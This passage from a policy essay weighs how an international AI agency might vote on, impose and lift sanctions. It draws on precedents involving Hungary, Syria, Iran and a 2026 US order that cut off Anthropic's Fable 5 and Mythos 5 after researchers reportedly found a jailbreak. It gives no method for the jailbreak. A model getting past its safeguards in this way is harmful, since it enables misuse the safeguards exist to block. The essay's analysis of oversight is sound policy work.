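Two countries exploited this. The European Commission, the Union's executive, started the procedure against Poland in December 2017 over political control of the courts, and the Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. The Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promised to veto any finding against Poland, and Poland's government promised the same for Hungary. The other governments held hearings for years but never voted on whether there was a clear risk, although it would have taken six governments, not just one ally, to block that vote. Many more than six were probably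 reluctant to condemn a colleague when nothing would follow.

The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition replaced the government that had caused it. Hungary's case was still open in late 2026, although Péter Magyar had defeated Orbán in the April election and had changed more than a hundred laws by November.

Ending the procedure takes a two-thirds majority in the Parliament, which started it and was due to decide in December whether to close it. Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) put this at 480 of 719 members if all vote. Magyar's allies in the centre-right European People's Party have 184 seats, and the conservative and far-right groups that always opposed the procedure have nearly 200, so together they need almost 100 more votes. In a debate on 24 November, Socialists, liberals and Greens thought it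 was too early to end the procedure, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*. Hungary's new government could therefore remain under a procedure that members started because of the previous government.

### Withholding money from Hungary

While Article 7 was stalled, the Union created a narrower penalty with an easier vote. Under a regulation adopted in December 2020, governments can suspend payments from the EU budget if breaches of the rule of law put that money at risk. The Commission proposes a suspension and the governments adopt it by qualified majority, so a single ally of the accused government cannot block it.

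Poland and Hungary held up the EU's seven-year budget in protest against the regulation, and gave way only when the Commission agreed not to use it until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on it. The court upheld the regulation in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary that April. In December the member governments suspended about €6.3 billion in EU funding for Hungary, citing weaknesses in public procurement, anti-corruption work and rules on conflicts of interest.

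The decision took less than eight months from the formal start of the case, but bargaining affected the amount. The Commission had proposed to suspend €7.5 billion. Hungary was then blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax, which both required unanimity, and the governments settled all these matters together. A state that cannot veto its own punishment may still reduce it by using its veto on other matters. An American or Chinese government facing step 3 would have far more to bargain with than Hungary did.

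On 13 October 2026, ministers lifted the suspension by qualified majority, three weeks after the Commission said it would recommend doing so. By then Hungary could recover only €4.2 billion, because the rest had been lost or moved to other uses, according to Infostart's *Újabb milliárdok érkeznek Magyarországra az unióból, a diákok is örülhetnek* (2026). A third of the temporary suspension had become a permanent fine, although no one had voted for one. A temporary chip embargo would similarly leave its target permanently behind.

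It is uncertain how far withholding money changed Hungary's conduct. Orbán's government strengthened the independence of judges in 2023, and the Commission then released about €10 billion that it had withheld under other rules. But he did not dismantle his system of government. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian Socialist in the European Parliament and an opponent of Orbán, claims that the system collapsed because EU funding stopped in 2022. However, he lost more than three years later, in an election with many other issues. Freezing the money probably led to some reforms, whereas none can be clearly traced to the eight years Hungary spent under Article 7.

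### Syria and chemical weapons

The voting rules of the Fund and the European Union are more instructive, but weapons agreements cover a subject closer to AI. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons for AI in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls, including how each handled non-compliance. States have recently held formal votes against a member under two of these agreements.

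The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a 41-member executive council and a conference of all its members, currently 193. The council can ask a government to correct a violation by a deadline. If the government doesn't, the conference can suspend its rights. Both decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the threshold does not rise with the penalty.

Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. A joint UN-OPCW team could have investigated who was responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal that November, after the team had blamed Syria for another sarin attack, as The Trench recounts. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to give the organisation its own investigators, a decision Russia could not veto. In April 2020, the investigators reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had carried out the attacks.

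In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the attacks. Syria declared nothing, and on 21 April 2021 the conference took away its right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, and it was the first suspension in the organisation's history (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). The suspension came just over four years after the first attack. Establishing who was responsible took three of those years, and the votes and the deadline took only one.

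Reuters called the suspension "largely symbolic", and Syria went on withholding information until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, and they found munitions that Assad's government had hidden. In June 2026 the new government added sites and weapons to Syria's official declaration. The additions confirmed that the original declaration was false, as inspectors had suspected for years.

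Restoring Syria's rights required a change to the rules. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain them only after completing every measure the council had demanded. Even a cooperative government could not do this quickly, because it first had to find out what its predecessor had hidden. In November 2025 the conference allowed the executive council to restore the rights on the basis of progress, but said this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. At the end of June, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*.

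An AI agency could avoid improvising like this by writing partial restoration into each sanction. A new government that opened its data centres might regain technical help at once and new chips after an audit. The agency should also keep sanctioned countries as members, as happened with Syria, which lost its votes but kept all its duties to declare weapons and admit inspectors. The Fund's last step, by contrast, forces a member to leave. An AI agency that expelled a country for hiding a training run would lose its right to inspect that country's data centres.

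### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closer to having a rising threshold. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find a country in non-compliance by a majority of those voting. The board can also cut off technical assistance, but suspending a country's membership rights takes a two-thirds vote in the conference of all members.

Inspectors had been asking Iran since 2018 about traces of uranium at places it had never declared. The IAEA's board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 urging Iran to cooperate. Support for these was falling, and the one in June 2024 received 20 votes with 12 abstentions, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN News, 2025). The finding came about six years after the failures to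 cooperate that the resolution cited, and more than 20 years after the secret work that inspectors were asking about.

The wording of IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is useful to drafters because the board's findings are much easier to prove than a secret weapons programme. The board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully, and separately that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. An AI agency could likewise make a finding about missing chips without having to prove a concealed training run.

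The board put off deciding when to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the only body that could impose heavy penalties. Reporting Iran required a separate resolution, which the board passed almost 15 months later, on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions and one country barred from voting because it had not paid its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). UN sanctions on Iran had already returned through the separate snapback procedure.

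The board had reported Iran to the Security Council before, in February 2006, after finding it in non-compliance in September 2005. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused. No voting rule changed between then and 2026. Russia and China were willing to accept Council action in 2006, but in 2026 they joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Further Council action is therefore unlikely.

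Iran cooperated less after each vote. It responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). When the board passed another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections. By November 2026 inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

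The votes are not to blame for all of this. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States later joined the attack. Iran has since argued that it cannot admit inspectors while it is under threat of attack. The case shows a danger for any agency whose findings a powerful state might treat as permission to use force. Governments that dislike the accused but fear a war may abstain, even when they believe the evidence.

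### Who counts as voting

Two of these decisions passed only because abstentions did not count. The OPCW conference needs two thirds of members "present and voting", according to the OPCW's summary of its rules. Syria's suspension received 85% of the votes for and against, but only 64% if the 34 abstentions are included. The European Parliament voted 448 to 197 to start the case against Hungary, with 48 abstentions, which is 69% without the abstentions and 65% with them. Hungary challenged the count in the Court of Justice and lost.

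When a decision requires a fixed number of votes, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The OPCW's executive council needs 28 of its 41 members, and its July 2020 demand to Syria got 29 votes. If the IAEA had needed two thirds of its whole board, or 24 votes, the finding against Iran and the referral would both have failed, the referral by one vote.

Many governments abstain when they accept the evidence but don't want to offend the accused or its protectors. Because the council of fifteen uses fixed numbers, it would need those governments to vote yes. If the treaty instead required four fifths of those voting and five members abstained, eight votes, a bare majority of the council, would be enough for step 4. The treaty could count only the votes for and against in steps 1 and 2, where a mistake would do little harm, and keep fixed numbers for the harsher steps.

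### Comparing the cases

| Case | Vote needed | Time to the decision | Sanction | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and Zimbabwe | 70% of voting power | 2 years 4 months from the first arrears | Loss of votes, after loss of loans | Repaid its main debt under the same government |
| Fund and Sudan | 70% of voting power | 9 years from the first arrears | The same | Resumed payments under the same government |
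| Article 7 and Hungary | No vote against, for the finding | None after 8 years | None | Little change until a new government |
| EU budget and Hungary | 15 of 27 governments with 65% of the population | Under 8 months from the formal start | €6.3 billion suspended | Some reforms, then many more under a new government |
| OPCW and Syria | Two thirds of those voting | 4 years from the first attack | Loss of votes and offices | No cooperation until a new government |
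| IAEA and Iran | Majority of those voting | About 6 years from the first failures cited | A finding, and a referral 15 months later | Less cooperation, in wartime |

A lower threshold did not reliably bring a faster decision. The IAEA needed the smallest majority and took six years, partly because its members hoped that Iran would eventually explain itself. The Fund needed 70% and acted against Zimbabwe in less than half that time. It had little to investigate, because a missed payment is obvious immediately. For the OPCW, establishing the facts took three times as long as everything that followed. Of all these rules, only unanimity prevented a decision altogether.

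The kind of sanction seems to affect conduct more than the size of the majority. Governments that lost money, or the prospect of it, made at least some concessions while they were still in power. Zimbabwe and Sudan made payments, and Orbán changed the rules for judges. Assad conceded nothing when Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, because a government willing to use sarin could do without a council seat. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the IMF's two successes were both with poor countries. But they suggest that an AI agency shouldn't expect much from suspending a member's vote, and should start by withdrawing something the member would miss.

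These cases offer no evidence of how the top of the scale would work. Fund members have reached the 70% threshold at least four times, including when Liberia lost its votes in 2003, but no arrears case has ever come to an 85% vote. The threat may have been enough, or members may never have thought they could find the votes. None of the four institutions has imposed a sanction as severe as cutting off a country's general compute.

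### Borrowers and AI powers

When the Fund's penalties work, it is because the borrower needs the Fund. A country in arrears loses access to the Fund's loans and often the goodwill of other lenders. The countries that might need an AI agency in this way are those that rent their computing power abroad or import all their chips. For them, steps 2 and 3 would be like losing a credit line, and Zimbabwe's payments are some evidence that such a government might comply.

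Sudan, Zaire and Zimbabwe each had well under 1% of the votes in the IMF. Their treatment shows that creditors can agree to discipline a small debtor, but not whether 12 governments would vote to sanction the country that makes their AI models. A leading AI state is in the opposite position from these debtors, since an agency would need American chips more than the United States needed the agency. The nearest equivalent in the IMF would be penalizing its largest lender, which has never happened.

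An agency could make the large powers need it a little more. If members agreed to buy chips and hosted access only from countries in good standing, an American violation would put export revenue at risk. The agency might also offer shared warnings of dangerous incidents or inspections of rivals' data centres, which the United States and China cannot easily get on their own. These benefits would probably not sway a government confident of winning the race for advanced AI, but one that was unsure and feared what its rival was building might value the inspections enough to stay.

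## When the agency reacts too strongly

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered an American company, Anthropic, to keep its two newest AI models from foreigners. Within hours nobody could use them, including Americans. A single government acted in a great hurry, without an international agency or a vote, but it did roughly what the council of fifteen would do at step 2.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

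Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and that the order followed about a day later.

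| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person can use them; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 23 June | Legion, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows listed American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

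The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The controls lasted 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned in stages. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back, but on 30 June it was still negotiating access for other domestic and foreign partners. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter lifting the controls limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. It is unclear when foreign partners regained access.

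The two sides disagree about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one demonstration attack. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the government imposed the controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Even if the jailbreak was serious, shutting off every user in the world was a very broad response.

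The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model is an export, since the user never receives the weights. American rules treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export only if someone "releases" the technology itself, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access is not enough. The same rules do not count sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the reply Commerce might make, that a user can train a rival model on the hosted model's answers.

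Legion, an American firm with software developers in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded every power the government could claim. It dropped the suit after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

Rasser argues that the government had nothing between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He proposes a new agency with four levels of response:

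- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring;
- for moderate help to people misusing the model, narrower access and more record-keeping;
- for a high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass, temporary restrictions and controlled access;
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

In an emergency, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy and publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The Atlantic Council likewise wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence.

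Neither 30-day limit would have shortened the 18-day shutdown. The 72-hour check might have, because an independent evaluator could have reported by 15 June. The evaluator would still have had to decide which of Rasser's levels applied, which was the whole dispute. Anthropic proposes to score jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little effort they need and how easily others could discover them. Governments could use such a scale to argue about measurements instead of loose descriptions, though they should be wary of one that AI companies drafted for themselves.

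The council of fifteen could unintentionally repeat the mistake. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* blames gaps in identity checking for turning a targeted order into a blanket one. If 5% of a provider's customers are in the sanctioned country and the provider cannot tell which, shutting off everyone would cut off 19 other customers for each one the council meant to reach. Before voting, the council should ask providers which customers they can distinguish and how long they need to do it. However, providers would have to collect data on nationality, and the target could use the delay to copy as much of the model's ability as possible.

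### Punishing an innocent country

Bad records, a misleading witness or a vote along alliance lines can lead to a wrongful sanction. A higher voting threshold makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. The main safeguard is a review by people who took no part in the original finding. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends that American companies get written notice, a chance to respond and correct the problem, fixed deadlines and an appeal. A country facing step 3 could reasonably ask for the same protections.

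Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the council needs nine votes to impose a sanction, so that, as in the earlier example, it sanctions 87% of guilty countries and 1.5% of innocent ones. Reviewers then lift the sanctions on four in five of the sanctioned innocent countries and, by mistake, on one in 20 of the sanctioned guilty ones. If guilty and innocent countries come before the council equally often, reviewers will free between three and four guilty countries for every innocent one. The review is still worth having if a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the ratio that produced the nine-vote threshold, but it would do more harm than good if the two errors were equally bad.

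Review can also come too late or produce conflicting rulings, as it did in another of Anthropic's disputes. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how its models would be used. About five months later, a judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A treaty should name one reviewing body and give it a deadline. It should also let that body finish a case after the sanction has ended, which did not happen in Legion's suit, because an innocent country may still want a ruling that clears its name and supports a claim for compensation.

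The UN Security Council's sanctions on people and groups linked to al-Qaeda are a useful precedent. An independent ombudsperson reviews requests to leave the list. Under Resolution 1989 (2011), if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member takes the matter to the Security Council. The agency's council of fifteen could use similar reverse voting in favour of the accused, so that a sanction ended on the reviewers' recommendation unless 12 members voted to keep it. Governments that relied on secret intelligence would then have to show it to the reviewers or risk losing the case.

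### Depositors, drivers and patients

Sanctions on one organisation have already cut cloud services that many others depended on. Amsterdam Trade Bank belonged to Russia's Alfa group, but most of its roughly 23,000 customers were Dutch and 6,000 were German, according to Sterling's *Amsterdam Trade Bank, part of Russia's Alfa Bank, declared bankrupt* (2022). After Russia invaded Ukraine, American and British sanctions paralysed the bank's payment systems. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reports that Microsoft and Amazon closed its cloud services and several of its computer systems stopped working. A court declared the bank bankrupt in April 2022, although GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that it had not run out of money.

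The cut-off then locked the bank's bankruptcy trustees out of its email until a Dutch court ordered Microsoft to give them access, under threat of fines of €10 million a day, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. The trustees argued that American rules had given Microsoft another month to comply.

Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost Microsoft's services in July 2025 after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Its employees lost access to their work email and company data, and turned to an Indian provider to communicate. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The refinery also cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed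 Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners ending their contracts. The case is therefore better evidence that a company can suddenly lose access to its data than that losing software causes fuel shortages.

Both providers' customers complained that Microsoft had gone further than the law required. If it had, that was sensible, because a provider risks a large fine if it serves a sanctioned customer and usually risks little if it drops a permitted one. A general exemption for hospitals and banks will not help much while that remains true. The Security Council faced a similar problem when banks refused lawful payments for aid agencies. In Resolution 2664 (2022), it exempted humanitarian work from asset freezes across its sanctions. The agency's council of fifteen could publish a list of exempt users before it votes on step 4, promise not to penalise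 providers that serve them, and fine providers that cut them off.

An operator could hide prohibited computing on exempt chips. If the council exempts 5% of a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s for a hospital's use, those 5,000 chips could reach the strict limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days at 40% of their top speed. They would take nearly 16 years to reach the looser limit of 10²⁷. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the chips were doing the hospital's work if the strict limit applied, but could leave a modest exemption alone under the looser one.

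Compensation can help the people an exemption misses. The Dutch central bank opened its deposit guarantee on the day Amsterdam Trade Bank failed (DNB, 2022). The guarantee covered each customer for up to €100,000, whether or not the sanctions were justified. An agency could hold a fund to pay bystanders just as quickly, but a delayed diagnosis or a lost lead is harder to value than a deposit. Legion claimed in a lawsuit that its harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors moved ahead while it waited, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, but the claim was never tested.

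It is harder to decide who should compensate a wrongly sanctioned country. If the members who voted for the sanction had to pay, they would examine the evidence more carefully before voting, but they would also have a strong financial reason never to admit a mistake afterwards. A common fund would avoid this problem, but members who had voted against the sanction would then have to pay for an error they tried to prevent.

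### Leaving and building a replacement

Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how little a penalty can do when a country can easily leave. Canada had promised to cut its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were far above that. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and would lose the right to sell emission permits. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, roughly two weeks before the target period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty. The cost of complying probably mattered more to Canada than the penalty did, but a harsher penalty would have given it another reason to leave.

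North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but inspectors still lost their access.

Finke's paper for a July 2026 workshop examines how an agreement limiting training compute should end. It recommends a five-year term and lets a member withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly catch up, and members would need time to respond. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

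Four months' notice of withdrawal is very short for an agency with sanctions. A government could give notice when inspectors first asked about missing chips and leave before they reached a finding. The treaty could keep the case open after the member left and apply the sanction to violations committed before then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes further, requiring 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. Governments may see such terms as a trap and refuse to join. Finke also warns that a state that cannot leave lawfully is more likely to break the rules, especially if other members cannot physically stop it and it risks only its reputation.

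A country can also remain a member while making itself immune to sanctions. Suppose it can import chips for 10 a year or make worse ones at home for 14, and a year's embargo would cost it 50. Importing is the better choice as long as the chance of an embargo in any year is below 8%. An innocent government makes the same calculation, using the chance of a mistaken or politically motivated sanction. Once a country has built its own factories, it has much less reason to go back to imports when the risk of an embargo falls, so an agency may be able to use a chip embargo effectively only once against each country.

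Customers may switch suppliers even before a sanction reaches them. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the email of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after President Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reported that the court nonetheless planned to replace Microsoft's software with an open-source alternative. At the time, the United States was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court. Rasser sees the same reaction among American allies, who are hedging against dependence on American technology because they find export decisions unpredictable.

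The agency can weaken a sanctioned country's incentive to build its own chip industry by making sanctions short and their end predictable. A country that expects an embargo to last six months has little reason to spend ten years building one. But short sanctions are easier for a guilty government to wait out.

### Using access as leverage

Khan's case alarmed Europeans because the dispute had nothing to do with software. Trump had accused the court of unfounded actions against the United States and Israel. Lawfare describes a resulting fear in Brussels of an American "kill switch" for the digital services Europe relies on.

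*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how such power arises. Networks that look decentralised, such as banking and the internet, often run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The article's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

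An AI agency would deliberately combine two powers in one institution, since its inspectors would learn what members do with their chips and its council could cut off their supply. Farrell and Newman stress that to use such powers, a state needs suitable laws and institutions as well as a hub on its territory. Without an agency, a government that wanted to cut a rival off from compute might have to improvise a legal basis, as Commerce did in June, but an agency would already provide one.

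A threat of sanctions can work without a vote. If a government thinks a sanction would do it 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of passing, it should be willing to concede anything worth less than 10 units to make the threat go away. A large country could use such a threat to demand a trade concession from a small one, and no record of the bargain would reach the council. The treaty could require that an accusation, once made, go to the technical body even if the accuser withdraws it. This would make bluffing risky, since the evidence would come out, but it would also prevent some honest disputes from ending quietly.

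Wide discretion makes the threat easier to make. In the letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order also cut off allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts this with a White House memorandum's position that no vendor should be able to disable AI that American forces depend on.

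A closed list of violations, with a published finding that ties each sanction to one of them, would stop the council from using step 2 in a dispute over tariffs or a criminal court. But the list will miss dangers its drafters did not foresee, and in a fast-moving field there will be many. Members could add a new violation by 12 votes and apply it only to later conduct. This would protect a country from rules invented for its case, but the first country to commit each new violation would go unpunished.

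### Getting access back

Lutnick lifted the June controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on these and future models. He could reimpose restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments, according to DW. The promise about future models went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. The two sides also settled the terms in private, so the next company learned little about how to avoid a shutdown or end one.

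When the council of fifteen imposes a sanction, it should publish the conditions for restoring access. Those conditions should address only the violation, such as a concealed training run.

| What the country does | What it regains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the run and admits inspectors | General compute | It restarts the run elsewhere |
| Gives inspectors free access for three months | Hosted access to the newest models | Its engineers use them to improve their own |
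| Accounts for its missing chips | New chips and training permits | It diverts the new chips too |
| Reports accurately for a further year | Ordinary inspections and full benefits | It has learned to hide better |

A country would regain access to hosted models before new chips, so restoration does not simply reverse the steps. A provider can close an account again within hours if the country cheats, but delivered chips are hard to recover. Commerce did something similar in June, when it first allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, the less protected model. The technical body could certify that a country had met each condition, and access would return unless 12 members objected. The body's staff would then face the same pressure as the European Commission does over deficit fines.

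Every sanction also needs an expiry date, but frequent renewals make a justified sanction more likely to lapse. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. If the council must renew every two weeks, a sanction needs 12 renewals to last six months and has only a 28% chance of getting them all. If the council renews every three months, the sanction needs one renewal and the chance is 90%. Short periods therefore make most sense at step 4, where each extra week of a mistaken sanction does great harm, and longer ones at step 3. When a renewal fails, the sanction could fall by one step instead of ending altogether.

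A sanction needs an expiry date even if the agency publishes the conditions for restoring access. A country whose officials really did lose their chips can never account for them, so it could never meet the third condition, and without an expiry date the sanction would never end.

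## When the agency reacts too weakly or too late

Notice, a hearing and an appeal protect a country that has been wrongly accused, but they also give a country that broke the rules time to finish the prohibited work. AI systems may improve a great deal in that time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the length of task that these systems can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If that rate held during a 24-month procedure, the length would double six times, a 64-fold increase.

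### Six doublings, or three

If a procedure lasts *T* months and task length doubles every *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>. Small differences in *d* therefore change this factor a lot over two years.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months, and two newer models have since exceeded the 4.7-month trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

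*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measure on 20 November. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in task length over 24 months |
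|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate for hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 times |
| 7 months | The earlier trend that Anthropic gives | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate for hacking tasks, February 2026 | 34 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic, June 2026 | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's update, as Faisal relays it | About 100 times |

If doublings come every four months, there would be two in the eight months the European Union spent deciding on Hungary's money, and 12 in the four years between the attack on Ltamenah and Syria's suspension.

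An order can go out of date while the council is still debating it. A step 2 order that listed models by name would miss their successors, and a provider can improve a model without renaming it. For example, AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. The order should therefore cover every model that a provider releases or updates after a certain date. Limits on training compute also go out of date because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data keep making models trained with the same amount of compute more capable.

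### What task length leaves out

A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as useful or dangerous. AISI's figures are for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and they understate what models can do because the tests tightly cap how much text a model can process. Human experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

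The measurements are also very noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the task length for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

AI systems do worse on real work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares test results with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's systems handled real tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and Google's handled tasks of nine minutes. Estimates based on tests were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. AI systems are particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new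 tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Performance on real work is nonetheless improving. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

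METR also spent 11 weeks studying progress inside Anthropic. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

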